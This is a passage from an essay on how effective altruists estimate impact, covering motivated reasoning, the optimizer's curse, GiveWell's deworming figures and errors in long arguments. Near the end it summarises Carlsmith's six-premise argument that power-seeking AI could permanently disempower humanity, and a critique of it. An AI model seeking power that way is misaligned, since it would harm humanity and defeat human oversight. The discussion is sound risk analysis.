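For the third step, Zhang listed three conditions that encourage motivated reasoning: ideological reasons to prefer an answer before looking, poor feedback with little reward for being right, and an insular group that seldom meets respected outsiders who disagree. Zhang thought effective altruism met all three. The list admittedly came from 10 to 20 minutes' thought, and it left out favourable features such as the community's habit of open debate. One reader objected that effective altruists gain status by arguing well against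 views their peers hold, so their incentives favour dissent. Zhang replied with a personal example of having strong ideological reasons to believe that people can predictably do a lot of good. That seems to me a fair reply, because a researcher can win applause for attacking a particular charity or cause but would have to look for another job after ceasing to believe that careful research finds much better ways to help.

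One objection to the fifth step is that donors could simply discount every estimate. Zhang replied that discounting takes effort and works only if the bias is uniform or at least predictable. Donors can correct the figures if they know that all of them are about 2.6 times too high, but not if they know only that each is somewhere between accurate and six times too high.

Zhang tested the fourth step with two predictions. If motivated reasoning is common, people who look for errors should mostly find ones that favour the organisation's preferred conclusion, and closer reanalysis should usually lower estimates of impact.

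### What happened when people checked

The first two cases depend on what people would have done anyway. In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours took credit for a number of valuable career changes. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, later asked some of those people in more detail what they would have done without the advice. 80,000 Hours has since reported that some of them described its role as much smaller than it had claimed. It now surveys employers too, who can confirm whom they hired but are poorly placed to know what the person would otherwise have done.

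Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, estimated its impact in 2015. It assumed that 5% of members would stop giving each year, and it discounted future donations by 3.5% a year, a rate from British government guidance. Zhang thought the 5% looked too optimistic in hindsight, and noted that effective altruist organisations were then treating money as losing 10–20% of its value for each year they had to wait. These choices matter a great deal. For a member who gives $1,000 a year, starting now:

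- 5% attrition and a 3.5% discount rate make the pledge worth about $12,200 today
- 5% attrition and a 10% discount rate make it worth about $7,300
- 10% attrition (an invented figure) and a 10% discount rate make it worth $5,500

After subtracting the donations that members would have made without a pledge, Giving What We Can also applied the average drop-out rate to the rest. But the people who would have given anyway are probably the most committed, so those whom the pledge persuaded are likely to drop out faster than average. All these choices raised the estimate. The organisation's leadership and direction had changed substantially by 2021, so a calculation from 2015 is poor evidence about its current methods.

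Bias may also affect estimates of how well other people's projects would work. John Halstead's 2018 critique of Animal Charity Evaluators found errors in its cost-effectiveness estimates that mostly made the charities look better, as Zhang's first prediction implies. Zhang hoped that the organisation had improved but saw no reason to assume so. By 2021 it treated cost-effectiveness as one criterion among several, which makes any bias harder to find because critics have fewer numbers to check.

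The evidence on cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, is more ambiguous than Zhang first suggested. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat, paid the consultancy CE Delft to study whether producers could make it cheaply. CE Delft's 2021 report described a route to roughly $6 per kilogram by 2030, whereas the engineer David Humbird had earlier estimated about $37 even under fairly favourable conditions. The sponsor's hopes may explain some of this gap, but so may the studies' different aims, since CE Delft worked out what would have to go right for the price to fall that far. Humbird's own funder, Open Philanthropy, also had good reason to hope that cultured meat would be cheap. Zhang later compared the two studies at length and reached only tentative conclusions. In 2022 Zhang and a colleague at Rethink Priorities forecast only limited production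 through 2050.

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how to feed people if a catastrophe blocks out the sun. It was one of the few groups working on existential risk to publish a cost-effectiveness analysis of itself. An outside reviewer's estimate was lower but still large. The reviewer commented that ALLFED was uniquely transparent rather than uniquely bad, and Zhang added the comment to the post. The reviewer was also amused that Zhang had called the review "moderately rigorous", since the reviewer had called it shallow. This is a small example of a writer describing evidence in a way that favours the thesis. In 2022, ALLFED's researchers published a fuller model in a journal, which again strongly favoured their own kind of work.

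The last case is about readers as much as researchers. Development economists launched Giving Green to recommend climate charities, and effective altruists quickly shared its advice and donated based on it. A critic then examined several of its original recommendations and could not agree with any. Zhang suspected that people had accepted the advice too easily because they liked being able to recommend a climate charity that didn't sound strange. Giving Green later dropped one of the disputed choices, the education fund of the Sunrise Movement, an activist group. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a changed decision, because donors might otherwise have given their money elsewhere. It is unclear whether they donated out of wishful thinking or because they trusted a new organisation that had made mistakes.

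Readers of the post offered some counterexamples. The Center for Applied Rationality, which taught effective altruists to reason better, decided that its early curriculum had achieved little and abandoned much of it. Another commenter, who investigated possible grants related to AI, usually concluded that a project was almost as likely to do harm as good. GiveWell's lookback on New Incentives contained an error that motivated reasoning doesn't predict, since it missed about 18,000 deaths averted by a grant that GiveWell would have been glad to praise.

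### Bias or selection?

Analysts with no preferred answer could have produced much the same record. Suppose an organisation makes unbiased but noisy estimates for 20 programmes and funds the top two. Those two probably ranked highest partly because of errors in their favour. Anyone who re-examines their estimates will therefore tend to find such errors and lower the estimates, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. Zhang left this point out of the post but acknowledged it in the comments.

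Selecting high estimates can also lead to disappointing reanalyses, which greatly weakens the inference from the second prediction. Suppose a run of disappointing reanalyses is 90% likely if motivated reasoning is common and 80% likely if organisations merely select high estimates. Seeing such a run should then raise someone's confidence that motivated reasoning is common from 50% to 53%. The first prediction provides no stronger evidence if critics examine only the programmes that organisations chose.

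Better data could separate the two explanations. Reviewers could reanalyse all 20 programmes, including the 18 that nobody funded. If selection were the whole story, errors would lean high among the winners and low among the losers, and would roughly cancel over the full set. If analysts wanted good news about everything, the errors would lean high throughout. (This test fails if analysts also talk down the options they dislike.)

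Kunda's work suggests a stronger design, in which people with opposite hopes assess the same evidence. A funder could give one charity's data to two teams, one that wants the charity to pass and one that wants it to fail, and compare their answers. Or it could hide the charity's name until the analysts had settled their inputs. Either method would directly measure how much wanting an answer changes the estimate, without waiting for a grant's results.

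The choice of cases is a further weakness. When a commenter remarked that Zhang's evidence was itself open to selection bias, Zhang agreed and called the theoretical part of the post stronger than the empirical part. Zhang thought the post gave strong evidence that there is some motivated reasoning in effective altruism, but only "some probability" that it is common, and suggested that someone review a representative sample of the community's impact assessments. A year later Zhang criticized the post more harshly for treating effective altruists as a single group, although a small core makes the most important decisions and few if any of the examples came from that core. Zhang also knew of no important decision that the post had improved.

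The dispenser case is better evidence of such bias than anything on Zhang's list. The monitoring figures were wrong in the direction everyone involved had hoped for, and GiveWell had not selected them from a set of noisier figures. But some of the faults, such as the incomplete household lists, could have arisen even if no one had wanted a particular result.

### Suspicious convergence

A conclusion can look suspect before anyone has checked the figures. In 2016 Gregory Lewis, a doctor and writer on effective altruism, warned against what he called "surprising and suspicious convergence". He imagined someone who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts, learns that the listener cares mainly about human welfare, and then claims that giving to the opera is the best way to improve that too.

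Lewis's reasoning is statistical. If a hundred options are scored on two measures of how good they are, and the measures have a correlation of 0.8, which is high, the option that comes first on one measure will usually be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Its expected score on the other measure is about 2 standard deviations above the average (0.8 × 2.5). That is still very good, but at least one of the other 99 options will probably score higher. Someone who claims that an option is best on both measures may be right, but is more likely to have chosen the option first and found the second argument afterwards.

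One commenter on Zhang's post admitted to something similar. After adopting consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action matter morally, they began eating more animal products, reasoning that abstaining used up willpower they needed for more important work. Nearly all of their rough cost-benefit analyses came out the way they wanted, and they had never checked whether most of the supposed trade-offs were real. They saw the same danger in longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, because people can justify almost any project by its small chance of improving a vast future. Others replied that longtermism doesn't allow this, since a longtermist still has to find the project that improves the odds most. That reply doesn't address the commenter's worry, which was about how people use the theory.

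Convergence can occur without bias. A cheap vaccine may be the best choice for several independent reasons, and two causes can share a solution. But convergence is a reason for researchers to recheck their conclusions, and this applies to the critics too. Zhang, for example, became a vegetarian for one set of reasons and later came to think that very different reasons mattered more, but remained a vegetarian.

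## Why does the top-ranked option tend to disappoint, even when no one is biased?

Lewis's arithmetic about suspicious convergence also applies when one measure is an estimate and the other is the true value. The programme with the highest estimate is probably good, but probably worse than its estimate, because an error in its favour may have helped put it at the top. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it occurs even if every estimate is unbiased.

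### Choosing the highest estimate

Suppose that three programmes would each save exactly 100 lives, and that an evaluator's estimates are unbiased but contain noise with a standard deviation of 20 lives. The evaluator funds whichever programme has the highest estimate. The highest of the three estimates will average 117 lives, so on average the chosen programme will save 17 fewer lives than the evaluator expected.

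The gap between the winner's estimated and true value tends to grow with the number of options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good options. On average, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Effective altruists try to consider many causes and charities, which is sensible but creates more chances for an overestimated option to rank first.

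*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that holds for any distribution of noise. The top-ranked programme's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best programme, and its true value is no higher than the best programme's. Its overestimate (its estimate minus its true value) must therefore be at least as large as the best programme's, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. So the top-ranked programme's overestimate averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever noise could put a worse programme on top.

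The curse weakens as the programmes become easier to tell apart. The table covers three programmes whose true values are evenly spaced. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their original figures for this case, which were wrong because of a mistake in their simulation.

| Gap between neighbouring programmes, in standard deviations of the noise | Chance of choosing the best | Average overestimate, as first published | Average overestimate, corrected |
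|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

An evaluator who chooses correctly almost three times in four will still overrate the winner by about half a standard deviation.

The curse is also weaker when the options share the same errors. If every malaria programme's estimate uses the same mortality rate, a mistake in that rate raises or lowers all the estimates together and doesn't favour any one programme over the others. But it can still make malaria rank above other causes.

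### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is *shrinkage*, which means moving a noisy estimate towards a prior expectation, by more the noisier it is. The prior expectation is what one would have predicted before studying that particular programme. If both the true values and the noise follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the correction is

adjusted estimate = prior mean + a × (estimate − prior mean)

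a = 1 / (1 + (noise SD ÷ true-value SD)²)

where SD stands for standard deviation. The factor a is the share of the variance among estimates that comes from real differences between programmes. It equals 1 if there is no noise, and it approaches 0 as noise swamps the real differences.

| | Well-studied programme | Speculative programme |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mean | 0 lives | 0 lives |
| True-value SD | 100 | 100 |
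| Noise SD | 50 | 200 |
| a | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Estimate | 300 lives | 600 lives |
| Adjusted estimate | 240 lives | 120 lives |

The speculative programme now looks half as good as the other, after first appearing twice as good. It would need an estimate above 1,200 lives to rank first. It still has about a 12% chance of being the better of the two, so it may be worth more research before anyone rules it out.

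If the two programmes had the same prior and the same noise, the formula would shrink both estimates by the same proportion and leave their order unchanged. A donor who only wants to know which is better could ignore the curse, but it would still matter to one who compares the winner with a fixed standard. With a prior mean of zero and a = 0.8, a programme estimated at 7 times GiveWell's benchmark would fall to 5.6 times, which is below the current minimum of 6.

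In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) makes a similar distinction, that the curse is the optimiser expecting too much, not deciding badly. He also recommends *The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal. The simulations in that post show that decisions do get worse when some options are noisier than others.

Titotal first simulated 30 programmes with a true-value SD of 100 lives and a noise SD of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the top-ranked programme's estimate was typically about 50 lives (roughly 25%) too high, although that programme was actually the best slightly more than half the time. Titotal then made half the programmes speculative by raising their noise SD to 200, without making them any better on average. A speculative programme came top in 93% of runs and was usually the wrong choice. A donor who ignored the speculative programmes would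 have saved nearly twice as many lives. Shrinkage did slightly better than ignoring them. It favoured the well-studied programmes 90% of the time and raised the share of correct choices between the two kinds from about 30% to 75%.

### Do the real differences dwarf the noise?

These results depend on titotal's assumption that the true values of speculative programmes are no more spread out than those of the others. If their true values also varied four times as much, a would be 0.8 for both kinds, and the speculative programmes would need no extra penalty. One commenter objected along these lines that causes differ so much in expected impact that the curse is minor compared with other problems in effective altruism.

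It is hard to know how far to shrink an estimate because nobody observes the true values. Dragicevic's figures for health programmes are estimates too, and noise widens their range. Suppose the estimates for a group of speculative causes have an SD of 224. True values with an SD of 100 and noise with an SD of 200 would produce that spread, but so would true values with an SD of 200 and noise with an SD of 100. An estimate of 600 lives should shrink to 120 in the first case and to 480 in the second. The well-studied programme, at 240, would be the better choice only in the first case, and a donor can't tell from the estimates alone which case applies.

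Companies that test changes to their websites are better placed because they can measure the outcomes of many experiments. They still overrate the changes they select if they use the same experiments to choose them and to estimate their effects, as Mudd and colleagues (2025) explain. The bias is worse when the measurements are noisier or the true effects are smaller. But a company can rerun a winning test, and the second estimate is unbiased if it is independent and played no part in the choice. This method requires no prior. A charity evaluator could similarly ask a separate team to make its own estimate for the chosen programme without seeing the first figure, though two teams that relied on the same trial would share its errors.

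Titotal found hardly any discussion of the optimizer's curse among effective altruist groups other than GiveWell. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, commented that the curse was an issue for Coefficient Giving too, and that it was one reason to divide money between several worldviews instead of giving it all to the one that appears best.

### Karnofsky against literal estimates

GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, makes much of the same argument without using Smith and Winkler's term. Karnofsky was criticising donors who multiplied several rough guesses, admitted the result was very uncertain, and used it anyway because it seemed as likely to be too low as too high. By that logic, someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should walk on if they make a wild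 guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives.

Most people would trust a restaurant's average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews over another's average of 5 stars from three. Karnofsky pointed to a beer-rating site that adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. The same formula would give the first restaurant 4.70 stars and the second 3.97.

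Karnofsky then applied shrinkage to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens enormous harm unless you hand over $10. A donor who ranks options by expected value seems obliged to pay, since a large enough threat outweighs any small probability. Discounting the claim by 99.99% doesn't help, because the stranger can always make a bigger one. Suppose, however, that the prior has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and that a claim of size X has noise with an SD of X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 only about 0.001, so above 1, larger claims count for less.

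The philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that raw estimates need adjusting but disputed the shape of the prior. He thought a normal distribution was wrong for the mugging case because it makes extreme values almost impossible. Even health programmes don't quite fit the standard curves, because some save more money than they cost and so have no upper limit on their cost-effectiveness. The choice of prior matters well beyond the mugging case, because someone who thinks a few actions achieve thousands of times more than the rest should shrink a very high estimate much less than Karnofsky did. It is hard to see what data on existential risk could settle who is right.

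Karnofsky replied that Giving What We Can seemed to rank charities by one set of published figures without examining how uncertain they were. Ord accepted that the figures played a dominant role, and explained that the group quoted them unadjusted because it had not yet computed adjusted ones. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, also from 2011, reported major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates.

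Another reader, David Barry, showed how much the choice of prior could matter. He assumed that a published cost of about $100 per life saved described a charity in the top 5% of its field. A typical charity would then save a life for about $260 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, or about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000.

Karnofsky did not think anyone could write down a good prior for most giving decisions, and preferred to rely on intuitions that draw on more experience than a formula can include, but admitted that people can use a gut feeling to justify believing whatever they like. Correcting for noise by intuition can therefore allow the motivated reasoning that explicit calculation was supposed to restrain.

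### Wrong-way reductions

In 2019, Chris Smith, a former analyst who had been responsible for GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness models, argued that shrinkage could rarely solve the optimizer's curse. His Coverage Critic post, *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, accepts that the curse is a serious problem for effective altruists, including those who never write down a number, because picking the most exciting of several vague impressions also selects for errors. To set the prior that shrinkage requires, an organisation could use a long record of forecasts and measured results, but most effective altruists have no such record, and some of the causes they care about are entirely new.

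Chris Smith borrowed the phrase "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman for an attempt to solve a hard problem with a simple method that requires something nobody has. The advice to apply Bayes's rule is simple, but an analyst without a good prior has only replaced the question of how good a programme is with the question of what to expect from programmes of that kind, which may be just as hard. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a 2011 post by Luke Muehlhauser, called the solution "rather straightforward".

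The same worry applies to the probabilities that go into an estimate. Anyone can check that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads by tossing it many times. Chris Smith could imagine giving a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone will build a working computer emulation of a human brain in their lifetime, then reconsidering and saying 1 in 100, and settling on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. Both probabilities enter a calculation in the same way, although the 1 in 1,000 could easily have been ten times higher or lower. An analyst who compares many such guesses will tend to favour the causes for which they happened to come out high.

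Chris Smith also objected to Karnofsky's gut priors. Smith argued that if an intuition really is a prior, the person who has it should be able to draw it as a probability curve and do the calculation. Karnofsky thought people can rarely do this reasonably, which suggested to Smith that the intuition was ordinary good judgement and that calling it Bayesian made it sound more rigorous than it was. Smith offered no replacement formula, but recommended learning more about each subject, looking at it through several models, and funding projects whose results would soon show whether those models worked.

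Chris Smith is right that nobody can calculate the factor a for most speculative causes, but leaving an estimate unadjusted amounts to setting a at 1, which is correct only if the estimate contains no noise. A funder who can't say whether the right factor is 0.1 or 0.5 still knows that it is below 1, and that it should usually be lower for a guess about brain emulation than for a trial of mosquito nets. That may be enough to decide some close comparisons, but not to rank causes whose estimates differ by factors of thousands.

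### Should GiveWell rank programmes by a pessimistic figure?

Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for critiques of its work, proposed a mechanical rule. GiveWell would put a range on every input, simulate the whole calculation many times, and rank programmes by the 20th percentile of the results, which the true value has an 80% chance of exceeding. Programmes with weak evidence have wider ranges, so they would fall furthest.

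GiveWell rejected scoring programmes by a pessimistic percentile in December 2023, mainly because it already discounts weak evidence when it chooses its inputs. It takes the trials of seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value but keeps only 13% of the measured effect of deworming on income. Using a pessimistic percentile as well would penalise deworming twice. It would also sharply lower the scores of good programmes. The Ugandan nets that GiveWell scored at 18, with a middle range of 7 to 27, would get less than 7. GiveWell would rather adjust inputs than final scores because its staff have some sense of how much a deworming pill could plausibly raise someone's income, but much less sense of which cost-effectiveness scores are plausible.

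Applying Haber's rule to the two programmes in the earlier example supports GiveWell's view. If an analyst draws the ranges around the raw estimates, the 20th percentiles are about 258 lives for the well-studied programme and 432 for the speculative one, so the rule still picks the wrong programme. If the analyst shrinks the estimates first, the 20th percentiles are about 202 and 45. The rule then picks the right programme, but makes it look more than four times as good as the other, when the best estimate is that it is twice as good.

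GiveWell did find places where it had failed to follow its own method. To estimate how much insecticide-resistant mosquitoes reduce the value of nets, it averaged laboratory tests within each country. The tests were so noisy that in many countries the share of mosquitoes killed ranged from 0% to 100%. GiveWell cut its estimate of the nets' effect by 59% in Chad but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. This adjustment alone made nets look about twice as effective in Nigeria. GiveWell thought it might have directed money away from Chad as a result, and planned to move such figures towards a common expectation for the region. Noise may therefore have changed a funding decision without any bias, although GiveWell didn't say how much money was involved.

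GiveWell's estimates for the rotavirus vaccine had a similar fault. They implied that the virus caused 2% of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar and 36% in the Nigerian state of Bauchi. Yet the vaccine had cut severe gastroenteritis by 54% in an Indian trial. GiveWell expected the correction to matter little, because rotavirus is only one of several diseases that its vaccination programmes prevent.

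If every input is a fair average of what the true value might be, GiveWell needs no further correction. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that someone who chooses the highest of several properly shrunk estimates won't be disappointed on average, and will make better choices than someone who uses the raw figures. But the proof assumes that the prior matches reality. An analyst whose prior is too vague will shrink too little and still be disappointed. Because GiveWell rarely observes true values, it can't tell whether its own adjustments or Haber's rule would work better. Its lookbacks offer a partial test, since good and bad surprises should roughly balance if the adjustments are right, but that test requires far more than five grants.

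### Deworming

Deworming shows how much can depend on a single adjustment. School programmes give cheap pills to every child without first testing for parasitic worms. The direct health benefits seem modest, and the main argument for the pills is that treated children may earn more as adults.

That argument rests largely on one trial in Busia, in western Kenya, which the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer began in the late 1990s. Researchers traced the children about 10, 15 and 20 years later. Averaged over these surveys, those who had received more deworming had incomes around 11% higher, but the estimate was noisy. By the usual statistical standards the result for earnings could easily have been chance, and the result for household spending fell just short of significance. Chris Smith listed further reasons for doubt:

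- worm infections in Busia were far heavier than those in most places that run programmes today
- the researchers had randomised the trial in an unconventional way
- none of the health measures they recorded could easily explain such a large gain in income
- the treated children had gone into noticeably different occupations, which was also hard to explain

The optimiser's curse is most dangerous in cases like this, where many treatments could conceivably raise adult incomes and the one with a striking result attracts attention. GiveWell responded by multiplying the 11% gain by 0.13, which reduced it to about 1.4%. If treated as shrinkage towards zero, this adjustment implies that the noise in the trial was about 2.6 times as large as the spread of effects GiveWell thought plausible. GiveWell chose the 0.13 by informal judgement, partly because the trial had found only muted effects on intermediate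 outcomes such as years of schooling.

Even 1.4% is valuable if it lasts for a whole working life and the pills cost very little. But the measured effect on earnings fell from roughly 26% in the first of these surveys to 7% and then 4%. In *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, GiveWell gave a 50% weight to the possibility that the benefit really fades, and cut its estimate by a further 10%. Miranda Kaplan, who worked for GiveWell, wrote that this hardly changed its overall view. Before the cut, GiveWell's scores for individual programmes ranged from −1 times the value of cash, in part of Zanzibar, to 38.3 times in Kenya.

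The evaluator SoGive based its own adjustment on evidence about weight gain, schooling and cognition as well as the Kenyan incomes. Its results were somewhat lower than GiveWell's but still close to the level GiveWell required. This is mildly reassuring, though both evaluators depended heavily on the same trial.

In August 2022 GiveWell took four deworming programmes off its list of top charities because their results were too uncertain, as Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* reports. GiveWell told Evidence Action, which runs one of them, that GiveWell's opinion of their cost-effectiveness had not changed. The optimiser's curse alone doesn't justify removing them, because once an evaluator has shrunk an estimate properly, a donor who wants to do the most good on average has no reason to penalise it again for uncertainty. But many donors who use the list want to be confident that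 their gift will help, and GiveWell could still fund deworming from a separate pool.

In March 2024 GiveWell recommended that Open Philanthropy give $4.4 million to Evidence Action's deworming programme (*Evidence Action's Deworm the World*, 2024). By May 2025 it no longer treated deworming as a priority. It then recommended a $1.4 million grant to continue support in four Nigerian states and fund a final year in Kenya and one province of Pakistan. The grants were small for the staff time they took, and GiveWell had become less confident that further rounds of treatment were worth the cost. It had estimated the Nigerian programmes at 11 to 15 times the value of cash, when its minimum was 10. If the right multiplier for the Kenyan trial were 0.09 instead of 0.13, those estimates would fall to between about 8 and 10, and most of the programmes would be below the minimum.

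Checking past grants has not made that multiplier any more certain. In a January 2026 lookback on its Indian deworming grants, GiveWell put their value at 8 times its benchmark, with a middle range of 2 to 16. Government data showed that the share of children treated had risen from about 55% to 80% within three years. The estimate would have been about 25 times the benchmark if GiveWell had credited Evidence Action with the whole increase, but it assumed that treatment would have expanded somewhat anyway. It did not re-examine the effect of the pills on adult income.

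GiveWell had doubts about Kenya for a different reason. Between 2012 and 2022, the share of Kenyan children with intestinal worms fell from about 32% to 6%, yet GiveWell still assumed in its model that, without its funding, children would face the same risk of infection as before the programme began. The model therefore probably overstated the value of continuing the programme, and measuring the pills' effect on income more precisely would not have corrected this.

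## How can explicit models and long arguments produce false confidence?

More precise measurement can't correct the kind of error GiveWell made about infection rates in Kenya. *Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the numbers that go into a model, such as how much a deworming pill raises adult income. *Structural uncertainty* is doubt about whether the model has the right form, such as whether infections would return to their old level if the pills stopped.

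A simulation that draws each input from a range, like the one Haber proposed, captures only parameter uncertainty. For the Kenyan programme, it could vary the price of the pills and their effect on income ten thousand times, but infections would return in every run because that assumption is built into the model. An analyst can add a second model in which infections don't return and weight the two, but this covers only the alternatives that somebody has thought of.

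### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Structural errors matter most when a calculation gives a very small probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagined a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means "the argument is sound", the probability a reader actually wants is

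P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) stands for the probability of X given A. Suppose the argument looks solid and has only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The two terms are then

- argument sound: 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion
- argument flawed: 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million

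The total is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Papers can also contain serious errors without being retracted, so one in 1,000 is not a pessimistic guess. A flaw may lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was flawed when he estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant theory but left the decay of lithium-7 out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

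Physicists made a similar mistake when assessing the safety of a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State. They estimated a chance of less than two in a billion per year that it would create a form of matter able to consume the Earth. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the published risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. The argument relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held up despite the flaw.

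A flaw can hide a lower risk as easily as a higher one, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. The formula therefore tends to raise estimates that put a catastrophe close to impossible and to lower those that put it close to certain, such as 99%. It usually changes an estimate of 10% very little.

A harder problem is that the answer depends on P(X|not A), the term people usually know least about. The table changes only this number and keeps the other two from the example.

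| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The formula shows why the one-in-a-billion figure shouldn't be trusted, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement. Shrinking an estimate toward a prior has the same weakness when nobody has a good prior.

It helps more to find a second argument that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Physicists gave three arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider wouldn't be dangerous. First, they would evaporate at once. Second, even stable ones would be dangerous only if they lost their electric charge, which known physics makes unlikely. Third, stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. If each argument had a one in 100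 chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. Arguments that share a theory or an author are more likely to fail together.

### A chain of six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at Open Philanthropy, breaks a common argument about AI into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true.

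| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are very capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
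| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. The central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations came to mind, and by May 2022 Carlsmith had raised it to more than 10%. Someone who remembers only the 5% will have a much more definite view than Carlsmith did.

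Multiplying probabilities like this can also give an estimate that is too low. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each 99% likely, but a cautious analyst gives no step more than 90%. The true product is about 90%, but the analyst gets about 35%. Splitting one step into two could lower the analyst's estimate further.

Multiplying the probabilities of premises also gives the wrong answer when the premises are connected. Suppose two premises both depend on whether developers can control what an AI system aims for. If control is hard, each premise is 90% likely, and if it is easy, each is 10% likely. If hard and easy are equally likely, each premise has a probability of 50%, and someone who simply multiplies them gets 25%. The correct figure is 41%, because if the first premise is true, control is probably hard, which raises the probability of the second to 82%. Carlsmith asked for probabilities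 that already include such updates, but warned that people struggle to imagine having learned that a premise is true.

Leaving out some routes to the outcome also makes the product of the probabilities too low. An AI system might seek power even if it lacked one of the listed abilities, or somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith thought the product was a lower bound for this reason and would have added a percentage point or two.

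But skipping the chain can make an estimate too high. Someone who directly estimates the chance of an AI takeover may not notice how many separate things have to happen. An analyst who is worried about AI might also overrate every premise. If all six were a fifth too high, the product would be about three times what it should be. Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is a weak check, since Carlsmith had deliberately kept the versions consistent.

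Carlsmith had two doubts about the argument as a whole. One was that very specific visions of the future generally turn out to be wrong. The other was that the friends and colleagues Carlsmith discussed these issues with most were "*heavily* selected for being concerned about them". Carlsmith tried to allow for both in the probabilities, but only roughly.

A critic can accept the six-part structure and still reach a very different number. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the usual argument for the third and fourth premises, that power is useful for almost any goal. Money is useful for most of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other things matter too. Supporters of the argument would have to show that AI systems will want power enough to ruin humanity to get it. Thorstad gives no probabilities, but someone persuaded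 enough to put each premise at 10% would get a product of 0.2%. Part of Thorstad's evidence is that a language model, asked about curing cancer as fast as possible, refused to give everyone tumours for research. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a more capable system would act when it had something to gain.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

A more elaborate model led to a more technical dispute. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI surpasses people at coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, though their median dates were later. They also published a model of when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

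The simpler of the model's two methods started from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's *time horizon* is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the AI can complete at a given success rate. The modellers took the current horizon to be 15 minutes at 80% success. They extended the trend until it reached the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need, which one forecaster put at six weeks and another at ten years. They gave about 45% of the weight to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

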